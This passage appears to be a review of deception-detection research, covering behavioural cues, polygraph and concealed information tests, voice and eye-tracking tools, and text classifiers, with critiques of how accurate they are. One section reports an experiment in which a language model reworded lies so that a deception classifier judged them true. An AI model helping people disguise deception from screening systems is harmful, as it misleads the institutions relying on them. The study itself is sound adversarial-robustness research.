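The simulations show only that worthless cues could have produced this literature. Luke concludes that nobody can tell from the existing studies whether a particular effect is real or a false positive, so some cues may be real. Hartwig and Bond's 2014 data also count against publication bias as the whole explanation, because lies were just as detectable in the 33 unpublished documents as in the rest of their 125. But flexible coding would affect unpublished work too, and Hartwig and Bond could include only studies that had been written up.

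### Leakage

Several theories try to explain why liars should differ from truth-tellers. One, which goes back to Darwin, is that people can't fully suppress strong emotions. Psychologists call this leakage. On this view, a liar's guilt or fear of being caught will show in the face or voice, sometimes as a micro-expression, a facial expression that lasts a fraction of a second. Frank and Ekman argued in 1997 that high stakes produce these emotions, so serious lies should be easier to detect than laboratory ones. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker made a similar argument in 2012, adding that a consequential lie is complicated to keep up.

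Hartwig and Bond's 2014 meta-analysis tested whether cues are more strongly related to lying when liars are highly motivated or emotional. The correlation between cues and lying was 0.55 for highly motivated liars, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for people with no special motive. It was 0.55 when strong emotion accompanied the lie and 0.51 when it didn't. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, only 16 of the samples involved high motivation, and most of those came from criminal investigations, where it is hardest to establish who lied. Porter and ten Brinke have suggested that serious lies come with different cues, which Hartwig and Bond did not test.

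If the result is right, it is probably because honest people have as much at stake as liars. Bond and DePaulo's data support this, since more motivated speakers seemed more deceptive to observers whether or not they were lying, especially when the observers could see them. If software reacts to strain as people do, it may also rate an honest person as more deceptive when their rent depends on a benefits call.

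### Effort, memory and checkable details

Most researchers now study what people say rather than how nervous they seem. Brennen and Magnussen give a plausible reason. Liars and truth-tellers both try not to look nervous, but a truth-teller can search her memory and report whatever she finds, whereas a liar has to invent details, remember them, and worry that any of them could expose him.

Cognitive load theory concerns the mental effort of lying. Interviewers who apply it try to make lying harder, for example by asking for the story in a different order, asking unexpected questions or encouraging people to say more. One meta-analysis put accuracy with such methods at about 70%, but critics who reanalysed the same data found a much smaller benefit and showed that the most favourable results came from the least reliable measurements. In a single study, eight hours of training raised the accuracy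 of experienced American police officers judging recorded statements from barely above chance to about 90%. Brennen and Magnussen note that much of the evidence for that method comes from one laboratory, and that suspects could learn to defeat it. These gains depend on how the interviewer asks the questions, so software that scores ordinary calls would not automatically achieve them.

Reality monitoring is based on the idea that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than inventions do. Criterion-Based Content Analysis, which trained assessors carry out by hand, rests on the same idea. The assessors also look for signs that a liar would be unlikely to fake, such as describing unexpected complications, admitting to forgetting things, or accurately reporting a detail without understanding it. This analysis is probably the most widely used method of lie detection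 in the world, and courts in many countries admit it as evidence.

Researchers who favour these methods, including Sporer and colleagues, argue that when people describe events, content cues are stronger than the general record suggests. Meta-analyses of Criterion-Based Content Analysis give them some support, finding medium to large effects, and reviewers of verbal methods often report accuracy of around 70%. But the error rates are still high. Even on a favourable estimate of the effect, a threshold that catches 95% of lies would also classify 75% of true statements as lies, and one that misclassifies only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Among the 10,000 callers, the second threshold would catch at most 18 of the 200 deceivers and wrongly flag 98 honest people.

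The 70% figure may be too high. Some of the studies behind it measured accuracy on the same statements they used to choose the best cut-off, which is easier than judging new statements. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that this adds about 12 percentage points, so the real figure would be closer to 58%.

The verifiability approach predicts that liars will give fewer checkable details than truth-tellers and more uncheckable ones, because they know that a convincing story needs details but that an investigator might look into them. A suspect's claim to have been on the number 25 bus, for example, is easier to check than a claim to have been alone in her kitchen. A meta-analysis with 28 comparisons found that truth-tellers did give more checkable details, with a moderate effect, but that liars did not give more uncheckable ones.

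Brennen and Magnussen consider the main finding fairly solid, but they note that most of the studies were too small, that the people who proposed the idea co-authored many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet demonstrated the method in the field. As the previous section showed, counting the details without checking them gives about 60% accuracy in a balanced test. Checking them is a different method, which that figure does not cover.

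Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what they hear by default, because most of it is true, and become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that observers judged truths more accurately than lies. It also helps to explain why people can be bad at spotting lies without suffering much for it.

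### The case for clusters of signs

Some researchers still defend nonverbal cues, including some with ties to a company that sells training in reading them. They mainly argue that averaging one cue at a time is the wrong test, because no single movement means much and a trained observer looks for several signs together. The commercial ties are a reason to examine the evidence closely, but they don't make the argument wrong.

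Hartwig and Bond's 68% accuracy gives some support to watching for clusters of cues, since it shows that combined cues can do better than unaided observers. But on average nearly half of the cues in those studies concerned the content of speech, and only a fifth were visible behaviour. The mix of cues made no significant difference to accuracy, so the data don't show that visible signs are worse. They also don't show that a person watching for clusters could reach 68%, because the formulas learned from cases where the truth was known and gave every cue a fixed weight, and a trained observer facing a stranger has neither advantage.

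Brennen and Magnussen describe a field divided about the future of this research. Some researchers have given up on nonverbal behaviour as a possible source of strong signs of deception, while others think better studies may yet find them. Both groups accept that nobody has found a reliable sign in more than 50 years and several hundred experiments.

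## Controlled tests of instruments that read the body, voice and face

Instruments can detect changes that observers would miss, such as a slight rise in sweating or a small widening of the pupils, so they might detect deception better than people can by watching and listening. In laboratory tests, the polygraph does outperform unaided observers. Its accuracy on real suspects is still disputed, and there is much less evidence for the newer instruments.

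### How a polygraph test produces a verdict

Most polygraph examiners use the comparison question test. The examiner asks directly about the crime, for example "Did you rob the Mart last night?", and also asks vaguer questions about the person's past, such as whether they have ever taken something that didn't belong to them. Both examples come from *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, explain that examiners phrase the vague questions so that everybody will lie, or at least feel unsure, when answering. A guilty person should then react more strongly to the question about the crime, and an innocent person to the vague one. The examiner scores the differences and adds up the scores. A total far enough in one direction counts as deceptive, one far enough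 in the other as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive.

The method assumes that an innocent suspect worries more about some old dishonesty than about the current accusation. The psychologist Aldert Vrij doubts this. In *The Polygraph*, a debate published by CREST, a British centre for security research, he argues that a man asked directly whether he murdered his wife will react strongly whether or not he did it. Vrij supports the concealed information test, in which only a person who knows the details of the crime should react to them.

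Examiners often score that test with David Lykken's method, which uses only sweating. The true detail earns 2 points if it produces the strongest response to a question and 1 point if it produces the second strongest. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, asked four such questions, each with five scored items, and treated a score of at least 5 of the 8 possible points as a sign of guilty knowledge. An innocent person whose responses were random would reach that score about 10% of the time. In their experiment, 2 of 17 innocent people did.

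### What the 57 studies found

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, but only 57 met its minimum standards and gave usable figures. The standards required, among other things, that researchers know independently who was lying and that the people scoring the charts not know. Fifty of the 57 were laboratory studies, usually of mock crimes, with 3,099 examinations of students, military trainees and other volunteers.

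The median accuracy index in laboratory studies was 0.86, according to the National Research Council. If scores follow the bell-curve model, a test with that index can correctly classify about 78% of liars and 78% of honest people, compared with 54% for unaided observers. Results varied widely. Among studies in which about 10% of honest people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43% to 100%. The committee found no explanation in sample size, study quality or funding source. Tests in newer studies were no more accurate than those in older ones.

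The seven field studies drew on 582 tests from the files of police forces and examiners. Their median index was 0.89, slightly higher than in the laboratory, but the committee considered the difference too small to mean anything.

### Why the real accuracy is probably lower

The committee expected the polygraph to do worse in practice than in either kind of study. Similarly, medical tests seldom perform as well in ordinary clinics, on patients with several illnesses, as they do in their first trials, where developers use clear-cut cases, expert technicians and fresh materials. Polygraph experiments also take place under favourable conditions. The examiners are well trained, the mock crime took place minutes earlier, and every participant knows whether he is guilty.

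Hardly any participants had much to lose. The result mattered to participants' lives outside the polygraph room in only one laboratory study, which was too small to be useful. Higher stakes could make the test more accurate, because liars would have more to fear, or less accurate, because honest people would too. The committee had no data that could settle this.

The main problem with field studies is that they often rely on confessions. Researchers often treat a case as solved if somebody confessed, but examiners tend to interrogate the people who fail the test, so the test affects which cases count as solved. For example, suppose police have 400 cases, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a worthless polygraph that half of all suspects fail. They test the two suspects in random order, stop as soon as one fails, and interrogate that person. Half of the guilty people they interrogate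 confess, and none of the innocent do.

- In 200 cases the police test the guilty suspect first. Of these suspects 100 fail, and 50 confess.
- In the other 200 cases they test the innocent suspect first. Of these suspects 100 fail, nobody confesses, and the cases stay open.
- The remaining 100 innocent suspects pass, so the police test their guilty counterparts. Of those 50 fail, and 25 confess.

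A researcher who collects the cases that ended in a confession will find 75 guilty people who failed and 25 innocent people who passed, so the worthless test will seem to have been right every time.

Real investigations are more complicated than this thought experiment, and some field studies had evidence of guilt besides confessions. Honts and colleagues complain that critics treat such thought experiments as evidence. They are right that this one can't show how large the bias is, but it does mean that high accuracy among cases with confessions is weak evidence that the test works.

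The error rate may also be higher than average for some honest people. The National Research Council thought that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty might react as liars are expected to, as might members of the stigmatised groups discussed earlier. Innocent suspects in criminal investigations are often believed to be guilty. Very few polygraph studies had looked at the effects of stigma or the examiner's expectations, so nobody knows how many more honest people in these groups fail.

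Guilty people can also try to beat the polygraph by deliberately changing the signals it records. All of those signals respond to deliberate effort, and such countermeasures seem to work in some laboratory conditions. The 57 studies mostly tested people who had no training in countermeasures, but a professional spy is likely to have had some.

Screening employees is harder still because the questions are general. Someone who once left a classified computer unlocked may not know whether he has to report it as a security violation. The committee found only one field study of screening. That study was flawed, and its results were consistent with the expectation that screening is less accurate. Polygraph examiners are more optimistic. *Testing the Limits of Evidence Based Polygraph Practices* (2016), published in the profession's journal, gives average accuracies of 0.89 for tests about a single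 issue and 0.85 for screening tests that cover several.

### The argument since 2003

Honts and colleagues combined 138 sets of results, including 59 that appeared too late for the National Research Council to consider, and got an accuracy index of 0.91. On average the tests flagged 87.9% of deceivers and cleared 84.3% of honest people. The researchers warn that both averages are doubtful because the studies used different scoring rules. They left out broad pre-employment screening. One of the researchers, Mark Handler, worked for Converus, which sells a competing lie detector.

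Even if those rates held for the 10,000 callers in the earlier example, 2% of whom are deceiving, the polygraph would flag 176 deceivers and 1,539 honest callers, so about 10% of its flags would be correct.

The meta-analysis also found a stronger correlation between the verdict and the truth when more was at stake, but its data can't show whether the stakes were the reason. The correlation was 0.61 in studies where nothing depended on the result, 0.65 where participants could earn something, and 0.76 where the consequences were real. All the studies with real consequences were field studies, which have the confession problem described above. Among the experiments alone, motivation made no significant difference. The higher figure could therefore come from the stakes or from the way researchers established who was guilty.

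Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, two long-standing critics of the comparison question test, reviewed the newer research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018). They concluded that the research had hardly improved in quality and that the test's error rate was still unknown. Honts and colleagues call most of the critics' arguments unsupported speculation. Both sides accept that the test does better than chance, but they disagree about whether anyone can measure its accuracy in real cases. The critics have the better argument on this point, because adding more field studies with the same weakness doesn't remove it.

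The concealed information test has stronger laboratory results. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* summarises 80 studies with 5,198 participants. The average effect size was 1.55, or about 78% accuracy under the bell-curve model. For mock crimes it was 2.1, or about 85%. Honts and colleagues object that nobody has established the test's accuracy in the field, where the few existing data suggest that it misses many guilty people. Investigators also need details that the culprit will remember and that nobody else knows, and few cases provide them. Even Japan, the only country that uses the test widely, runs about 5,000 a year, while its police investigated more than 800,000 criminal acts in 2018.

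### Voice stress and layered voice analysis

A voice analyser needs only a microphone, so police can use it without attaching anything to a suspect. Developers of voice stress software claim that the stress of lying changes tiny tremors in the voice. American police forces had spent millions of dollars on such programs by 2008, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008).

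The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, paid for a test of two popular programs on 319 recent arrestees in an Oklahoma jail. Interviewers asked them about recent drug use, and a urine test then showed who had lied, which is better evidence than a confession. On average, the programs identified 15% of the liars, and the institute reports that they were no better than flipping a coin. The 15% figure alone doesn't prove that the software was useless, because a program that rarely flags anyone will miss most liars even if its flags are accurate.

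Part of the problem is that a person has to interpret the output. The full report, *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, found that novices and experts agreed poorly when they read the same output, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.52 depending on the drug.

The same report describes a benefit unrelated to detection. The arrestees were much less likely to lie about drugs than arrestees in a similar project without voice software. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect, in which people tell the truth more often if they think a machine will catch them, whether or not it can. If a service hears fewer lies after installing voice software, that does not show whether the software is flagging the right people.

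JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, made the same point in 2008 when it joked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would cost far less than a voice stress system and could still persuade people that a lie detector was at work. The group called voice stress analysis "useless", Aftergood (2021) reported in *Quest for Truth* when the government released the review. JASON also considered radar, thermal cameras, eye tracking and lasers that measure heartbeats from a distance. Most were unproven for detecting deception, and none was mature.

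Layered voice analysis uses an algorithm that supposedly tells truth from lies and stressed speech from calm speech. Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009), in *Stress and Deception in Speech*, tested it on recordings of 48 people who held strong views on some issue. The speakers had to argue fiercely against their own views while believing that their peers would see or hear them, which gave them more reason to feel uncomfortable than most laboratory liars have. Neither the examiners nor the people running the test knew which recordings were which. The system failed to detect either deception or stress, so it failed at an earlier step than the polygraph, which does measure bodily arousal. Its rates of correct and false alarms also varied with the operator and the analysis used.

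### Eyes and faces

Converus's EyeDetect uses infrared cameras to record a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. An algorithm converts the measurements into a credibility score. The company assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that the effort shows in the eyes. The Intercept reports that the company claims 90% accuracy for a later version, EyeDetect+, which adds polygraph measures such as heart rate.

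The psychologist Ewout Meijer points out that lying isn't always harder than telling the truth. If someone asks what you did a year ago today, inventing an answer may be easier than remembering. He also makes the familiar objection to the polygraph measures in EyeDetect+, that honest people get nervous too. Russ Warner of Converus replies that no test could distinguish liars from truth-tellers unless eye changes were correlated with lying. That is true, but a weak correlation would not be enough to make a test reliable. Warner also cites a study of more than 300 people in which eye changes were much the same in the laboratory and the field. He acknowledges that the company hasn't tested EyeDetect for all its uses, which include marriage counselling and monitoring sex offenders.

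In 2020 a member of the company's advisory board said he didn't use EyeDetect. He thought the database was too small and came mostly from one laboratory, and he wanted other researchers to replicate the results first.

Celniak and colleagues tested eye tracking more recently, though not EyeDetect. Their 39 participants were mostly students and staff at a Polish university. Twenty carried out a mock theft of exam questions, and the other 19 waited. Then everyone took two concealed information tests, one with a polygraph and one with an eye tracker. In the eye-tracking test, participants saw four pictures at a time, one of which showed a true detail of the theft. The guilty tended to look at that picture for longer. The researchers trained a classifier on all but two of the participants, used it to classify those two, and repeated this until they had classified everyone.

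The classifier correctly judged 37 of the 39 people (94.9%). The polygraph correctly judged 30 of 34 (88.2%), after the researchers excluded five people who had breathed deeply or moved their hands during the test. If those five count as failures, the polygraph's accuracy drops to 77%. The difference in accuracy between the methods was not statistically significant.

The 94.9% accuracy is probably too high. The researchers tried many settings for each kind of classifier, then used the same 39 people to choose the best one and to measure its accuracy. Two other kinds, trained on the same recordings, were right only 64% to 74% of the time. The classifier was tested on people it had not been trained on, but the theft, questions and pictures were the same as in its training data. The participants also did not have to lie, because the test is meant to detect recognition.

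The classifier flagged none of the 19 innocent people, but with so few people tested, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. If the system flagged 15% of honest callers and 90% of deceivers on the phone line, only about 11% of the callers it flagged would be deceivers. Celniak and colleagues say that larger studies and field tests are needed before the system is used, and that a result should never be the only evidence against anyone.

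The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project applied the idea to faces. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard over a webcam, and software scored their small facial movements for signs of deceit. The theory that such movements reveal lying has little support, as the previous section explained. The project's published test used only about 30 people, so chance alone could move its accuracy figure by about 15 percentage points in either direction. MIT Technology Review examined several of these systems and judged the psychology behind them even flimsier than the polygraph's. Companies and governments were nonetheless starting to use them at borders, in job interviews and for insurance claims.

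### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The US Defense Department has been trying some of these technologies on its own staff. By 2022 it had tested EyeDetect at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. It then had Oak Ridge National Laboratory develop a new, government-owned algorithm for the system. Congress added $3 million for the work in the 2023 budget, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran field trials. The 2026 budget still mentions collecting EyeDetect data but lists no new money. Warner says that current rules allow agencies to use only the polygraph to assess credibility, and Converus has lobbied to change them.

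The responsible body is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances. It runs the centre that develops the department's lie detection methods, and says it evaluates new technologies with rigorous scientific methods. In 2003 the National Research Council recommended giving much of this research to organisations with no duty to detect deception and no commitment to a particular technique.

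The agency's "Modernizing Polygraph" project appeared to go further. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides and earlier statements indicating that, as late as July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that such tools had no scientific backing, would compound the polygraph's errors and might violate civil liberties. The worry about compounded errors is reasonable, because software that reacts to the same nervousness as the polygraph would not be an independent check on it.

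When Sternstein asked about these criticisms, the agency replied that its current research does not use generative AI, language models, vocal analysis, micro-expressions or the coding of facial movements. It said it will keep watching these technologies in case they become useful. The agency did not list eye tracking among these exclusions. It also did not address other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

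## Text classifiers trained on true and false statements

Researchers have been training software to find patterns of deceptive language for more than 20 years, mostly in written or transcribed statements. The software can't measure heart rate or voice from text, so it relies on liars choosing different words from honest people.

### Building a classifier

Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003), in *Lying Words*, built an early classifier in four steps that are still typical.

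1. They collected statements from 287 students, having told them when to lie. In three experiments, students argued for their real view on abortion and also for the opposite view. In a fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the reverse. In a fifth, they all denied stealing a dollar bill, which half of them had taken on instruction.
2. They turned each of the 568 statements into numbers. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) compared every word with a dictionary of more than 2,000 words. It then calculated what percentage of the statement belonged to each category, such as pronouns or negative emotions. The researchers dropped categories tied to a subject, such as religion, and kept 29.
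3. They trained a statistical model, which means finding the weights for the categories that best separate lies from truths.
4. They tested the model on statements they had not used for training. They trained it on four of the experiments, predicted who was lying in the fifth, and repeated this until they had left out each experiment once.

In the final equation, the strongest sign of truth was the use of words such as "but", "except" and "without", which had a weight of 0.419. A statement that uses these words one standard deviation more than average, and is otherwise average, has about 1.5 times the odds of being true (e^0.419). In a balanced test, that raises the probability of truth from 50% to 60%. Liars used fewer pronouns such as "I" and "she", more negative emotion words and more verbs of motion. The researchers suggested that liars distance themselves from what they say, feel guilty,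 and have too little mental effort left for fine distinctions.

A model trained on four of the experiments and tested on the fifth correctly classified 59%, 59% and 67% of the statements in the three abortion experiments, 53% of the descriptions of people and 48% of the denials of theft. The last two results are no better than guessing. The abortion results may be better only because the training data always included the two other abortion experiments. Truth-tellers used "I" and "me" more than liars did in all three abortion experiments, but not when describing people, and they used these words slightly less than liars when denying the theft.

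The article's summary gives higher accuracy figures, 61% overall and 67% for abortion. Both come from the final equation, which the researchers had fitted to the same statements, so they are probably a little high. Panels of human judges correctly judged 52% of the abortion statements.

### From word lists to language models

*Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies of 79 verbal cues, all using software to detect them. It found a small overall effect, though some cues differed as theory predicted. The effect size of 0.26 mentioned earlier averages the sizes of the differences as though they all went in the predicted direction, so it is the most that the average cue could have achieved.

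Liars' language doesn't always differ from truth-tellers' in the predicted direction. Most theories predict that lies will be shorter and less vivid, but *On lying and being lied to* analysed 242 transcripts of text chats and found that liars wrote more words than truth-tellers and referred more to seeing and touching. They also referred to other people more, whereas the liars Newman and colleagues studied did so less. Someone lying in a live chat has to keep answering, which might explain the extra words.

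Later classifiers use more of the text than earlier ones, which counted words in fixed categories. Many count every word and short phrase in a statement. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Transformers, such as BERT, also adjust each word's numbers to its context. Researchers usually take a transformer already trained on general text and fine-tune it, meaning they continue its training on statements labelled true or false. The newest approach, described in the next section, skips fine-tuning and asks a large language model for a judgment.

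### Twenty-five years of results

The earlier example of 10,000 callers used the 74.4% average accuracy that Loconte and colleagues reported. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers and could combine 3,653 of these, from 161 reports and 97 datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 71.2% to 77.4%. They searched the literature in March 2025 and again in January 2026 to add the rest of 2025, but the second search left out one of the seven databases. The results include nothing from 2026.

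They also estimated how accuracy depends on researchers' choices. The predictions below average over all the studies, including those with unequal numbers of lies and truths, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 74.4%.

| Choice | Option | Predicted accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning text into numbers | Word categories and similar features | 78.0% | 72.9–82.2% |
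| | Counts of words and phrases | 81.1% | 76.4–84.6% |
| | Embeddings | 79.5% | 74.6–83.4% |
| Type of model | Simple statistical model | 79.9% | 74.7–83.6% |
| | Transformer | 83.4% | 79.0–86.6% |
| | Large language model | 78.7% | 73.4–82.6% |
| Test data | Parts of the same dataset | 81.1% | 76.4–84.7% |
| | A different dataset | 76.4% | 70.7–80.7% |
| Source of statements | Offline experiment | 62.0% | 45.4–75.6% |
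| | Online experiment | 80.5% | 74.3–85.4% |

The choice of model makes a difference of only a few percentage points. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, probably because researchers mostly gave them instructions without training them for the task. Embeddings did 1.5 points better than word categories, and counts of words and phrases did better still. Transformers had the largest advantage, 3.5 points over simple models.

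Accuracy was 18.5 points higher for statements from online experiments than for those from offline ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online experiments help because they supply more training data, with a median of 1,031 statements per report compared with 277 offline. But the gap is uncertain, because the interval for offline accuracy includes both chance and the overall average. If true offline accuracy is near 62%, classifiers do only moderately better than unaided people in the experiments where researchers have the most control.

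Few of the studies meet the basic requirements for a trustworthy result. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video they had shown. Another 38.06% relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, although people sometimes base lies on true memories or add invented details to honest accounts. In 25.95%, researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes from other people's impressions. Researchers tested only 23.96% of all the classifiers on independent data.

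The estimates can be badly wrong. For labels based on weak inference, such as raters' impressions, the analysis predicts 12.8% accuracy. Reversing every answer from such a classifier would give 87% accuracy, so the figure can't describe real classifiers. Loconte and colleagues explain that nearly all of these labels belong to data collected from websites, so their model couldn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. Sources and labels also overlap elsewhere in the data, which is a reason for caution about the gap between online and offline experiments.

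The studies also cover a narrow range of lies. Of the reports, 41.52% studied fake reviews, 82.01% used English, and 63.67% examined statements that were invented outright. Only five focused on lies embedded in a mostly true account, and two on omissions. A benefit claimant who hides a partner's income would probably deceive in one of these ways, describing her week accurately apart from one fact.

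### Hotel reviews and court cases

A classifier uses any difference between the statements labelled true and those labelled false, whether or not it has to do with lying. If researchers collect the lies from one source and the truths from another, the classifier can score well by recognising the source.

The datasets that researchers reuse most, in 74 of the 289 reports, are hotel reviews with this problem. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and treated them as true. To get false ones, they paid 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, a dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a fake review by a happy guest. The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by using the same hotels, matching the reviews'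 lengths and leaving out TripAdvisor reviews by first-time posters.

In a study of hotel reviews, the best classifier was nearly 90% accurate at telling false reviews from true ones. Three students who read 160 of the reviews were between 53% and 62% accurate, and one of them called fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive. But the false reviews all came from paid workers who could consult the hotel's website, while the true ones came from people who chose to post on TripAdvisor. A later set of negative reviews has the same flaw. Its fakes again came from Mechanical Turk, and its true reviews came from six travel and review sites, including Expedia and Yelp, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021).

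To find out how much such differences matter, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, collected smartphone reviews from several sources. They asked phone owners on a recruitment website to write truthful or deceptive reviews of phones they had owned, and asked other participants to fake reviews of phones they had never owned. They also collected Amazon reviews of the same or similar phones, using only verified purchases, which they assumed were honest. They trained and tested the same kind of classifier on different combinations of these reviews. In each row, one figure is for positive reviews and the other is for negative reviews, and either may be the higher.

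| Difference between the true and false reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the writer was lying | 60.3–69.9% |
| Lying, and whether the writer had owned the phone | 66.2–74.2% |
| Lying, and which website the review came from | 84.4–86.9% |
| All three | 87.8–88.1% |

The classifier separated participants' honest reviews from Amazon reviews, which were also presumed honest, almost as well as it separated participants' lies from Amazon reviews. Its clues included commas and the words "smartphone" and "camera", which participants used more than Amazon customers did.

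Some Amazon reviews may have been fake, and the researchers reported results for the type of classifier that did best in most of their comparisons, which could make all the figures slightly high. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of nearly 20 points. The 88% with all three differences is close to the nearly 90% that Ott and colleagues reported for hotel reviews, which had the same three differences. A classifier's real ability to recognise lying in reviews is probably closer to the 60–70% in the first row.

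The second most reused dataset, found in 24 reports, contains transcripts from videos of public trials. The speakers had far more at stake than paid reviewers, but researchers had to infer who was lying from the outcome of the case. Courts can convict honest defendants and acquit dishonest ones, and a guilty defendant may say many true things on the stand. Worse, a jury may have disbelieved a witness because of the way she spoke. A classifier trained on verdicts would then learn to predict the jury's reaction, and would appear accurate when tested against other verdicts. Confessions cause a similar problem in polygraph research.

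Some researchers take their labels from a review site's own filter, such as Yelp's. Soldner and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on those labels can't outperform the filter, because it can only learn which reviews the filter rejects.

### New subjects and new speakers

Even when its dataset is honestly built, a classifier learns how people lie about that dataset's subject. Newman and colleagues' weak results on theft are an early example. Loconte and colleagues cite later studies in which classifiers that could recognise lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about people's plans. In their own analysis, testing on a different dataset reduced accuracy by 4.7 points on average. That drop is smaller than in the failures above, but a different dataset can contain the same kind of statement, such as another batch of reviews.

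Some cues to lying carry over from one subject to another within a language but not to other languages, according to Loconte and colleagues. Newman and colleagues expected pronouns to be a problem in languages such as Spanish, where a speaker can say "soy Bob" (I am Bob) without using a word for "I". *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews studies in which liars from individualistic cultures said "I" less than truth-tellers did, while liars from collectivistic cultures said it more. People speaking a second language may give simpler and less detailed accounts even when they are telling the truth, so a classifier that treats a lack of detail as a sign of lying could falsely accuse them more often.

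### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Velutharambath and colleagues asked whether anything in a text marks deception once researchers remove accidental differences between deceptive and honest texts. They defined deception by whether the writer believed the statement, as in the traditional definition of lying, because otherwise a classifier, or a language model that knows many facts, might score well by recognising false claims.

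In the improved design, each participant saw ten statements on general knowledge, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps, and chose the one they believed most strongly. After confirming the choice and giving their reasons, they wrote a persuasive argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 texts in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive. For an earlier German set of 1,031 texts, participants stated their beliefs only after writing, when arguing for a claim might already have changed their minds.

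None of the verbal cues the researchers measured had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three sets. They also examined four older English datasets, where some cues did correlate with deception, but not consistently. A varied vocabulary was associated with lying in three of them, contrary to theory. Higher LIWC scores for "authentic" language were associated with truth when people wrote about their opinions, but with lying when they wrote about their plans or subjects of their own choice.

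Velutharambath and colleagues trained classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. They measured F1, which combines the share of lies a classifier finds with the share of its accusations that are right, and averaged it with the same score for truths. Guessing scores about 0.50. On the new texts, both word-based classifiers and fine-tuned transformers scored close to that, and the transformers did worse than the simpler classifiers. On an older set of opinions about subjects such as euthanasia, the same methods scored 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers conclude that earlier successes probably depended on quirks of the datasets.

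The lack of significant correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers corrected for testing many cues, which made it harder for any one cue to count as significant. With 100 cues and 804 texts, for example, a cue would need a correlation of about 0.12, while the average cue in Hartwig and Bond's review had a correlation of 0.09. The classifiers' failure is stronger evidence, because a classifier can combine many weak signs.

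A bigger objection is that participants could argue about camels without recalling or inventing an event, while reality monitoring and the verifiability approach predict differences between accounts of remembered and invented events. Someone can also argue for a claim they reject by choosing true facts that seem to support it, so the text may contain few signs of the lie. Some participants may have used AI writing tools, though the researchers removed the cases they could identify. The study is strong evidence against a style of lying that appears whatever the subject. It is much weaker evidence about people who invent an event, such as a burglary in an insurance claim.

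### Reworded statements

Most tests use statements by people who weren't trying to fool a classifier. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a language model to reword statements, keeping the meaning, so that a classifier would reverse its classification. The classifier was about 78% accurate on ordinary statements. It was right less than half the time on reworded versions of statements it had first classified correctly and with high confidence, whether a person or the language model had reworded them. The language model was very good at making lies pass as truths and poor at making truths pass as lies, while people succeeded about half the time at both.

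The people and the model could see the classifier's verdicts as they worked, which a dishonest claimant normally couldn't. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to screen letters or forms. If an honest claimant and a dishonest one both ask a language model to tidy up a letter, the changes might make both letters look more truthful to the classifier and leave an honest person who writes unaided at a disadvantage.

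The experiment also shows that researchers sometimes use the word "deceptive" loosely. The classifier learned from stories that other researchers had created to compare recalled events with imagined ones, as Velutharambath and colleagues explain. Someone who invents a story on request isn't necessarily trying to make anyone believe it.

### Is accuracy stuck at 75%?

Loconte and colleagues argue that classifier accuracy has hit a ceiling of 70–75%. They cite the small gains from newer models and the similar accuracy, about 70%, of analysing content by hand and of interviews that make lying harder. They expect the ceiling to hold as long as researchers keep working in the same way.

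Many of these classifiers scored above their average, so it isn't an upper limit. The confidence interval of 71.2% to 77.4% reflects uncertainty about the average, and individual results vary far more. If differences between datasets and between reports follow a bell curve on the scale the researchers used, their figures imply that only about two-thirds of new studies on new datasets would average between 54% and 88%. Almost none of the variation is due to chance in small test sets.

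The agreement between methods is also weak evidence, since the correction quoted earlier would lower the manual methods' 70% to about 58%. The many studies of the hotel reviews probably raise the classifiers' average. Publication bias, which Loconte and colleagues couldn't test for, may raise it too.

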